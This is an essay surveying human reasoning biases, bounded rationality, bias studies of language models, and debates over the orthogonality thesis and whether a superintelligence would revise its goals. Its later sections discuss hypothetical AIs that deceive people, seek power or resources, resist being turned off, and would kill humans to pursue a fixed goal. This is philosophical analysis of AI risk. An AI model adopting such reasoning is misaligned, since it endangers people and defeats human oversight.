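In one study, shoppers preferred one of four identical pairs of stockings and gave mistaken reasons for their choice, though they had no grounds for any preference. Psychologists have documented dozens of errors in human judgement, so it seems odd to require an intelligent machine to reason as humans do. The best argument for requiring it is that many of these errors come from shortcuts, which any thinker with limited time, memory and data needs.

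### How people depart from the ideal

Economists traditionally call an agent rational if it maximises expected utility. A formal optimiser follows the same rule, with its score as the utility. This is a standard of instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to given ends, whether or not those ends are good.

People depart from this standard in predictable ways. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In one, a person receives $1,000, then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. Most people take the $500. In the other, the person receives $2,000, then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the gamble.

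In both choices, the safe option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who plays safe in one case and gambles in the other can't be maximising a utility that depends only on how much money they end up with, though a utility that also counted the pain of a loss could produce both answers. Psychologists call this a framing effect, because describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice.

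### When thinking has a cost

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that the ideal of perfect rationality leaves out the effort needed to reach a decision. Chess has a perfect strategy, for example, but no person or computer can find it. He suggested that people instead "satisfice", meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. He called rationality within such limits "bounded rationality".

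A small example shows when satisficing is the better strategy. Suppose a tenant can view up to 20 flats. Each is worth between 0 and 100 points to the tenant, with every value equally likely, and each viewing takes time and effort.

| Procedure | Average value of the flat | Average number of viewings | Net result if a viewing costs 3 points | Net result if a viewing costs 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
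| View all 20 and take the best | 95 | 20 | 35 | 93 |
| Take the first flat worth over 75 | 87 | 4 | 75 | 87 |

The full search finds a better flat but wastes far more effort when each viewing takes a lot of effort. When viewings take little effort, the full search does better than a satisficer who keeps the standard at 75, although a sensible tenant would then raise the standard.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a general theory. Out of all the procedures that a particular brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

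expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

Thinking takes time and attention that a person could have given to other decisions. The theory builds on bounded optimality, an idea from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware. Some program always meets this standard, but no computer can run AIXI.

Working out which procedure is best can be harder than the original decision, so an agent that did this every time would save no effort. Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution and learning have already worked out most of this, and people usually just apply the resulting rule. A system that only applied such rules would not be a formal optimiser, even if the rules were the best its hardware allowed. It would be like the plants Hubinger and colleagues describe, which benefit from a search they don't perform. Many practical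 systems combine search with learned rules, as AlphaZero does by searching with a learned filter.

One weakness of resource rationality as an account of people is that almost any habit looks optimal if the theorist can choose how heavily to count the time and effort of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths try to avoid this by testing each model's predictions against data, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather more evidence before deciding than the best strategy requires.

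### Can ignoring information improve a prediction?

On this account, people give up some accuracy to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) make a stronger claim in *Homo Heuristicus*: a heuristic can be more accurate than a complex method even if thinking takes no effort.

Their main example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person goes through a list of clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, starting with the most reliable. The person stops at the first clue that applies to only one of the cities and chooses that city. In 20 data sets on subjects from biology to economics, take-the-best made better predictions on average than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. It used 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists had guessed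 that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by dividing a method's error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias means going wrong the same way each time, and variance means scatter between predictions made from different samples of data. Noise is the error that no method can remove, and it is the same for all methods. A flexible method can fit almost any pattern, so it has little bias, but it also fits accidents in the sample, which increases its variance.

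Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 7. The simple rule has the smaller error even though it is wrong on average. If variance falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, the flexible method eventually has the smaller error.

| Amount of data | Error of the simple rule | Error of the flexible method |
|---|---|---|
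| Original sample | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| 1.5 times as much | 4 + 0.67 = 4.67 | 0 + 4.67 = 4.67 |
| 4 times as much | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 0 + 1.75 = 1.75 |

The reversal can be hard to find in practice. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other complex methods on the city problem. Take-the-best did at least as well as the others when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but worse when they learned from more. Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the cities the methods had learned from, which favoured memorisation. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best stayed ahead for every sample size. But Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an artificial environment in which take-the-best lost to a more elaborate version of itself.

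These results count against particular complex models, but not against maximising an expected score. AIXI's preference for short programs helps keep it from overfitting small samples, much as ignoring some clues does for a person. A forecaster that considered both take-the-best and regression could learn which to trust in each environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton are right that every method has to assume some patterns are more likely than others, and in AIXI the choice of reference machine sets that assumption.

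### Does a mind need many specialised tools?

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a mind does better with a toolbox of specialised heuristics than with one general tool that has many adjustable parts. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby goes further in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), arguing that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others, so there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence. He describes a capable mind as a bundle of "idiot savants", each good at one kind of problem, such as reading emotional expressions or avoiding contagion. The mind also has to settle conflicts between these savants, as when Tooby was halfway up a cliff and his terror of falling interfered with his need to reach safety.

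The no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s, supports a version of this law. If every possible pattern were equally likely, no learning method would beat any other on cases it had not seen. But the world is much more regular. A method suited to common regularities, such as causes that work the same way tomorrow as today, can do well on a huge range of real problems even if it fails on problems that never occur in practice.

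General learning methods have also done better than Tooby's law suggests. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same procedure, and language models learn translation, programming and mathematics largely from one training method. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers. Gigerenzer and Brighton expected such a flexible tool to predict poorly when data are sparse, but language models train on abundant data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues also showed that a model's error on new cases can start to fall again once the model is more than large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Flexibility therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy on new cases as much as the simple trade-off implies.

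However, a general method of learning can produce specialised tools, such as the separate pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition. So Tooby may be right that a capable mind contains specialised parts, even though nobody has to design each one separately. He also expected engineers to build specialised programs unlike any that evolution has produced, and saw no limit to how strange their thinking could be. On his argument, intelligence requires specialisation in practice, but not the particular specialisms humans have.

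### Intelligent people who reason badly

If good reasoning were part of what "intelligence" means, people who score high on intelligence tests should make fewer of the classic reasoning errors. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found in seven studies that many of these errors, including framing effects and the conjunction fallacy, had no correlation with cognitive ability. In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, people read a description suggesting that a woman called Linda is a feminist. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

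Other errors did become rarer as ability increased. Stanovich and West mention belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and probability matching, which is guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs. For example, if a card is red 70% of the time, many people guess red on about 70% of the rounds and are right only 58% of the time. Always guessing red would make them right 70% of the time.

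How strongly intelligence is related to reasoning biases depends partly on the type of experiment. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that framing, anchoring (being influenced by an irrelevant number) and several other effects are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. A person who never sees the other version has no chance to notice the inconsistency. Many of the participants were university students, whose scores vary less than the general population's, which tends to weaken correlations. Even so, according to Stanovich (2013), intelligence has very little relation to myside bias, the tendency to favour evidence and arguments for one's own opinion.

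One explanation is that intelligence tests measure how well people can think when they try, not how readily they try. The Cognitive Reflection Test is meant to measure how readily they try. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although a quick check would show that it costs 5. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that the test predicted reasoning errors well even after they controlled for other measures, including intelligence. Ability still seems to help with quick judgements. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) reports that when statistics conflicted with a stereotype, more able people were better at judging by the statistics and less able people were better at judging by the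 stereotype, even under time pressure.

A definition of intelligence that required freedom from these biases would therefore exclude many people whom everyone considers intelligent. However, a weak correlation can't show that human shortcuts contribute nothing to intelligence. Differences between healthy hearts probably explain very little about differences in IQ, yet nobody can think without a heart. Human intelligence could depend in the same way on shortcuts that everyone shares, and testing this requires studying a different kind of mind.

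### Do language models share these biases?

Language models learn from text by people who have these biases, and early models often copied them. GPT-3, for example, made the Linda mistake. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 questions about politics that people had answered in an earlier study. GPT-5 sometimes rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but unlike people, it never rated the pair as more likely than each event alone. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) gives the error rates as 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements and 58.5% of people's.

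Models trained to reason step by step come close to the economists' ideal when they choose between gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people with an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Among the leading models, the reasoning models' choices correlated with that agent's at 0.86 to 1, and the conversational models' at less than 0.5. People's choices correlated at 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles that bring out human departures from the ideal. None of the leading models chose much as people do. Describing the outcomes as gains or losses made little difference to the reasoning models' choices. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was mainly responsible for the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

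Several other human errors are rare in the better models:

- Only 30% of people avoided probability matching in the data used by *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), while every model tested chose the option that maximises correct guesses.
- Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, found belief bias in 12 of 14 models. In the best models it changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but in the weakest by up to 46.9.
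- If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on, rain becomes a less likely explanation. People usually make too little of this. In Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, most of the more than 20 models gave it greater weight than people did.

The last study also suggests that a human "bias" can be useful. People made more allowance than most models did for causes the problem didn't mention. Dettki and colleagues warn that the models' stricter reasoning may fail in real situations, where there are often unlisted causes.

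More reasoning does not remove every bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management problems, each with and without an irrelevant feature such as an arbitrary number. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. On average, answers moved towards the arbitrary number by 16% of the scale. Framing moved them by 34%, but in the opposite direction from people's answers. The study used only five problems for each bias. It also can't show what hours of reasoning would do, because the models reasoned little by current standards, with GPT-5.1 averaging fewer than 120 tokens.

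The results on framing seem to conflict, even though both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. A likely reason is that a model can calculate an answer to a gamble from the stated odds, but has no formula for a management problem. If so, training in mathematics removes a bias mainly in problems that mathematics can solve.

### Shortcuts under a limited budget

If shortcuts come from limited resources, machines with limited resources should take them too. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten recent models on questions about invented events. The models had only three actions, each of which could be used to search a small collection of documents or to open one of them. The first page of results always contained one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that supported neither.

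Nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often, by between 8 and 66 percentage points, when the misleading document was above the correct one. When the models received all the evidence at once, order had a detectable effect on only one of them. Saving effort can cause the error, as seen most clearly in Claude Opus 5. With the misleading document first, it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't open the correct document, and in none of the 58 trials where it did.

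The comparison is imperfect because an agent that used its three actions to search once and open both documents saw one document supporting each answer, while the full set of evidence had three for the right answer and two for the wrong one. For that agent, going with the first document was a way to break a tie. Limited effort also can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer in 69% of the trials in which it had opened the correct document.

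Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments shows that behaviour can look human without having a human cause. After being given a record of ten steps that had made no progress, eight of nine models were less likely to change their approach than after an irrelevant record of the same length. Qwen3-Next's rate of changing approach dropped from 87% to 23.5%. This resembles the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists have linked the effect in people to feeling responsible for the original decision, but Xiao and Yu detected no difference in the models' behaviour when they described the fruitless work as someone else's.

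Some of the models' biases may have nothing to do with saving effort. *CogBias* (2026) attributes them to statistical patterns in the training data. Bini and colleagues found that larger models of the GPT-4 generation gave more rational answers to questions about probability, but more human-like ones to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. They suspect that this is partly because developers train models on human feedback, which rewards answers that people like.

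### Must the shortcuts be human ones?

A machine with limited resources needs shortcuts, or heuristics, of some kind, and faster computers won't change that. Even in chess, a full search soon runs out of time on any hardware. A system that has to do well across many tasks therefore needs heuristics in practice. AIXI doesn't use them, and they are not required by definition except on views such as Pei Wang's that build limited resources into the concept of intelligence.

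The best shortcut depends on which resources are scarce, and these differ between people and machines. A person rounds numbers because long multiplication is slow, but a computer gains almost nothing by rounding them. A baseball player can't calculate where a high ball will land, but can reach it by running so that the angle of gaze to the ball stays constant. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that dogs do the same when they chase a Frisbee. A machine with good cameras and a fast processor could reach the ball either by using this rule or by calculating the ball's path.

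## Must an intelligent system be able to question its goals?

Shortcuts and exact calculations are both ways of reaching a goal, but neither shows whether the goal is worth reaching. The standard example of a worthless goal is that of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would understand people well enough to deceive them, and it would turn everything it could into paperclips, including people. A common objection is that a mind capable of outwitting humanity would surely notice that paperclips hardly matter, and so could not pursue such a goal.

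Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that people expect an intelligent system to be able to question its goals because they know only human minds. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The illustrators seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find women attractive. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

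Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On this definition, a paperclip maximiser that plans brilliantly is highly intelligent.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis showed intelligence and the other showed final goals, nearly every point on the graph would represent a possible agent.

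The main argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. In a formal optimiser, the world model and the objective are separate parts, so a designer can change one without changing the other. If someone reverses the sign of a chess engine's objective, the engine will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose. A system that relies on learned shortcuts would need more changes. AlphaZero's learned filter picks out moves that tend to win, so the program would need retraining, but the same training procedure could presumably produce a program that is very good at losing.

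The thesis comes with caveats:

- A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal.
- A system has a goal only if the goal shapes its decisions, which may itself take some processing power.
- A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.
- The thesis says which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence the goal they wanted.

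The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes the house is on fire will run only if they want to live. Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. If he was right, knowledge alone could not make the paperclip maximiser want something else.

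Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view of motivation, however. Even if some beliefs motivate people directly, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. The system might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but people often mistake it for a claim about which minds are likely. Statisticians call variables orthogonal when they are uncorrelated, so the name suggests that you can't infer anything about a system's goals from its ability. The arguments above don't show that. Ability and goals could still be correlated, just as height and occupation are, even though a seven-foot jockey is possible.

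There are good reasons to expect some correlation between ability and goals in the systems people build. Developers decide what to train, and most of them want systems that customers find useful. Language models get much of their ability from text in which people discuss what they care about, so they become more familiar with human concerns as they become more able. Bostrom himself expects some patterns, since a computer emulation of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, and a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build in than human values. None of this shows that very able systems will be benevolent. But the strong claim that ability and goals are uncorrelated in practice needs evidence about how training works, which arguments about possible minds can't provide.

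Only the weak claim bears on what "intelligence" means. A single possible paperclip maximiser would refute the view that intelligence includes good goals by definition, but only if people agreed to call it intelligent, and the original objection is that it is not. If intelligence is just skill at reaching goals, the thesis is nearly true by definition. The dispute is therefore about whether this definition leaves something out.

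### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that it leaves out the very thing that would make a superintelligence impossible to control. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity as follows:

1. The singularity claim: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
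2. The orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Conclusion: superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim needs general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on the goal. An argument that combines the two premises is therefore invalid, because the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through.

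| Meaning of "intelligence" | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| General | True | Doubtful |
| Instrumental | Doubtful | True |

If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks false. People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life and stop. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same.

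Now suppose both premises of the argument that AI is an existential risk are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero already has superhuman instrumental intelligence within its games, but it threatens nobody because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the world outside the game. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does this and realises that it would play better with more computing power and could not play at all without electricity. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can consider these things would not also ask whether chess matters.

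They illustrate the point with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. On the usual view, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet it apparently can't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

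Their comparison of a foot soldier with a general supports their argument less than they suggest. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But winning the war was the general's goal all along, and she has changed only an intermediate goal, which the orthogonality thesis allows.

Müller and Cannon consider two defences of the argument for existential risk from AI. The first is that no goal is really better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. They reply that people who warn about AI would then have to argue openly for this relativism, and could call human extinction bad only by their own standards. The second is that an AI might see that its goal was wrong but lack the motivation to change it, as people do when their will is weak. Müller and Cannon doubt that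 real moral insight can leave an agent unmoved. They also accept that they may be mistaken, and that a purely instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He considers four ways a superintelligence might fail to act on a better goal.

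| Possibility | Answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | Ruled out, because people can, and a superintelligence can do whatever people can |
| It can reflect but doesn't | Possible, and perhaps dependent on its design |
| It reflects but doesn't revise its goals | Likely, except in special cases |
| It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones | Ruled out, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve |

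His reply depends mainly on the claim that a superintelligence would reflect on its goal without revising it. To decide which of two goals is better, it needs a standard, and until it has changed its goal, its only standard is the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a million by switching to preserving ecosystems, keeping its goal is a thousand times better by that standard.

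The same reasoning can favour a change of goal. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maximiser rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

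Bostrom lists less dramatic reasons for an agent to change its final goals, such as winning the trust of partners who can inspect them or saving storage space. If storing part of an objective lowers the agent's score by 1 point, and that part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a 100-point difference, deleting it gains 0.9 points on average. In these cases too, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the old ones.

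Häggström also argues that a superintelligence could consider any of the thoughts that the Go program supposedly can't have, since people can. But it might not accept them as true, because greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when everything else is equal. If "better" means "leads to more pleasure and less suffering", the program may well agree that killing everyone would make things worse, but it would carry on anyway because it cares only about Go.

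This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since the program can have every thought on the list, but some of them don't affect what it does. Häggström is less convincing when he describes human flexibility about goals as a sign that people are confused about what they want. He says the human closest to a single-minded AI may be a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But many addicts wish they could stop, and few people would consider addiction an example of clear thinking.

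The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maximiser couldn't broaden its view and see that ecosystems matter more. He answered that an AI that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

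The assumption would fail if three controversial philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to obey them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but doesn't claim to refute it. Even if all three claims were true, humanity might not be safe. If the objective truth were that only the total amount of pleasure matters, a moral superintelligence might replace people with something that turned matter into pleasure more efficiently.

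Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI risk, suggested a picture that includes both positions. In it, an agent's goal changes as the agent reflects, until it becomes stable and further reflection no longer changes it. Most goals are stable in this sense if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only one is if the Tall Order is right. There could also be a moderate number of stable goals, in which case an agent's final goal would depend on the goal it started with.

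### What readers objected

The two philosophers also discussed their paper with readers online. One reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI say humans *could* lose control of it, whereas the paper said they *would*. The philosophers confirmed that they meant the stronger claim but acknowledged that the argument might not need it.

A more serious objection was that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not beliefs. An AI could believe that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips and still do it. The thesis doesn't imply, as the philosophers had thought, that an agent couldn't even consider such moral questions.

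Another reader offered a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length as an example of a system with broad intelligence and a fixed goal. The philosophers replied that AIXI isn't a counterexample because it can't reason about goals. But an AIXI that had observed people for long enough could predict their moral arguments along with the rest of their behaviour. It just has no step at which the conclusion of an argument could replace its objective. If "reasoning about goals" must include such a step, then general intelligence includes goal revision by definition, and the claim that superintelligence needs it is no longer based on evidence.

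One reader tried to show what it would be like to care only about Go. In the reader's example, you learn that everyone you know is in a secret prison, that the people around you are simulations without feelings, and that the prisoners will suffer for ever unless White wins a certain game of Go. You would think hard about bribery and about staying alive, and you wouldn't care whether winning that way was honourable. An outsider who didn't know about the prison would find your priorities monstrous, but you would be as intelligent as before.

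Others asked why reflection should lead everyone in the same direction, since an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become much cleverer without either changing sides. The philosophers replied that they assumed only that the results of reflection would not be random, and acknowledged having no theory of how goals relate to one another.

### Does being able to reflect lead to revising?

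To reflect on a goal, a system has to represent it, compare it with others and predict what would happen if it pursued each one. A superintelligence could do all of this, and any good planner does it with intermediate goals, which it drops when circumstances change. To revise a final goal, a system also needs a reason to prefer a different one, which the ability to compare goals doesn't provide. A historian, for example, can understand a fanatic's creed well enough to say what it would require in any situation without feeling drawn to it.

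People usually have reasons to question a goal because they want many things at once. Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. The adult gives up one goal for another that they already care about more. Someone brought up to count sand would likewise have a reason to stop, because they would get bored and lonely. A pure paperclip maximiser has no other desires that could give it a reason to question its goal.

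Some changes in people's goals seem to go deeper. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they don't particularly like children. He suggests that they may already want to become the kind of person who loves someone in that way. They may instead be replacing one final goal with another. Evidence from people can't settle this, because they rarely know what their final goals are, if they have any.

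An agent may also have a capacity that it never uses. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, notes that many people never seriously doubt that the outside world exists, though they are capable of doing so.

A system that can reflect on its goals is not necessarily disposed to revise them, at least if its every choice depends on one fixed objective. Today's language models only partly fit that description. Their aims may be mixed or inconsistent, and an argument might well change how they behave, though not necessarily for the better.

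### Kant on giving oneself laws

Immanuel Kant made the best-known case that reason judges ends as well as means. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they want something, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. A formal optimiser follows only the hypothetical kind. An autonomous being, in Kant's sense, gives itself laws by asking whether it could want everyone to act on the same principle. For example, if everyone short of money borrowed it with a false promise to repay, nobody would believe such promises, so a borrower who plans to do this can't consistently want everyone else to do it too.

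Müller and Cannon attribute to Kant the view that greater rationality or intelligence brings better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it. Kant's writing supports this attribution much better for rationality than for intelligence. He began the *Groundwork* by listing understanding and wit among the talents that can do great harm when the will that uses them isn't good. A decade later, in *Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they had understanding.

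Autonomy therefore seems necessary for moral responsibility but not for intelligence. People don't blame a flood, because no principle could have changed its course. If the paperclip maximiser could understand Kant's argument about promises but never act on it, we might not blame it either, though we would still have to plan for its intelligence.

### Parfit on irrational desires

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on any other day. He knows agony hurts just as much on a Tuesday and that the names of days are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational even though it involves no false belief.

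Parfit's man already knows that the day of the week makes no difference to pain, so he has no mistake for greater intelligence to correct. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational, saying only that such a man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and therefore highly intelligent.

The man seems foolish partly because he pursues his goals badly. On Monday he would pay £10 to move an operation from Wednesday, when it would hurt a little, to Tuesday, when it would hurt a great deal. On Tuesday morning he would pay £100 to move it back. He ends up with his original appointment and £110 less. A paperclip maximiser with a fixed objective wouldn't waste paperclips like this, so its goal can be just as odd without making it incompetent.

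Parfit's claim is about what people have reason to want. Philosophers can accept it and still say that a highly intelligent agent might want something else, though they would then call the agent unwise, or irrational in a broader sense.

### Reckoning and judgement

In the abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasted reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers excel at, with judgement, which he described as careful, dispassionate thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. He predicted that AI would produce world-changing reckoning systems but saw nothing in the field that came close to judgement.

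Mitchell (2026) explains Smith's reasons in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after Smith's death. Smith thought that the world doesn't come already divided into objects. An intelligent being has to make sense of it in a way that suits its projects, and must hold itself answerable to how things really are. This requires that the difference between being right and being wrong matter to the being itself. Smith thought that nothing matters to computers, and that their representations of the world matter only to us.

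He took a phrase for this from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979, in a discussion of language, that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises Haugeland's argument that some stories make sense only to a reader who knows what it is to feel guilt, shame or embarrassment. A computer has no sense of self for such experiences to diminish or enlarge. He thought even a translator has to understand why a story is embarrassing in order to translate it properly.

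Language models now translate and explain embarrassing stories without any sign that they have ever been embarrassed. This suggests that a system can do the translator's job if it can predict what embarrasses people. Haugeland could reply that the system still doesn't understand the story, but that would be closer to Searle's Chinese Room argument than to a claim about what a system can achieve.

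Smith's idea of judgement combines a commitment to getting the world right with an ethical commitment. An intelligent system needs some form of the first in practice, because a system that never corrects its picture of the world does badly, as the AIXI with the dogmatic prior does. But an optimiser has a motive to correct mistakes whenever they lower its score, and nobody has shown that it must care about getting the world right in any richer sense. A person can lack the ethical commitment and still be very good at finding out the truth, as a skilled blackmailer is.

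Smith used the word "intelligence" inconsistently. The abstract calls reckoning and judgement "two kinds of intelligence", so a formal optimiser would have one of them. But in passages that Mitchell quotes from Smith's 2019 book, Smith says that existing approaches to AI won't lead to "genuine intelligence", which implies that reckoning alone doesn't count. The abstract's usage is more useful because it lets us say both what reckoning systems can do and what they lack.

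Mitchell thinks his verdict on AI still holds, and that AI can't yet deal reliably with situations outside its training. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the broadest form of that claim, since the best models worked out unfamiliar games. But in Epoch AI's tests, models struggled to tell which of their findings mattered, which is a failure of judgement in the everyday sense. A system can fail in this way whether its goal is good or bad.

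Smith feared most that people would rely on reckoning systems for work that needs judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they came to expect less of human thought. Both fears make sense even if reckoning is a form of intelligence.

### The superwisdom claim

A bolder argument says that the skills can't come apart at all. Max Abecassis (2025), in *The Superwisdom Thesis*, which he wrote with the language model Claude Sonnet 4, claims that a superintelligence would inevitably be wise. The argument has four steps:

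1. Some arrangements are objectively better than others. A sphere, for example, encloses the most volume for its surface area.
2. A mind that can recognise such patterns in geometry must also recognise them in art and ethics, because a single ability does all three jobs.
3. A system that improves itself applies this ability to its own goals.
4. It can't keep a goal that it recognises as crude or destructive.

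A sphere is the best shape only for certain purposes. It suits a tank that should hold a lot with little material, but it is about the worst shape for a radiator, which needs as much surface as possible. We can use geometry to work out which shape suits a purpose, but not to choose the purpose. The claim that some arrangements are better regardless of what anyone wants depends on moral realism, or a similar realism about value in general.

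The claim that one ability does all three jobs also lacks support. AlphaZero recognises strong positions but has no ethics. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis by a route that people found ugly. Abecassis points out that language models respond to elegance and the golden ratio without special training, but they learned from a lot of text in which people praise both.

Even if a superintelligence recognised beauty and goodness everywhere, it might not value them. A commenter on the post made this objection, noting that an AI could appreciate an elegant equation because it describes a complicated phenomenon simply, which is useful for almost any goal. Abecassis had already argued that a system would contradict itself if it recognised elegance but kept an inelegant goal. But a system can know that its goal is ugly and still pursue it without contradiction, just as a builder can knowingly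 build an ugly car park. Only something like Häggström's Tall Order would ensure that a system that recognises beauty and goodness also values them.

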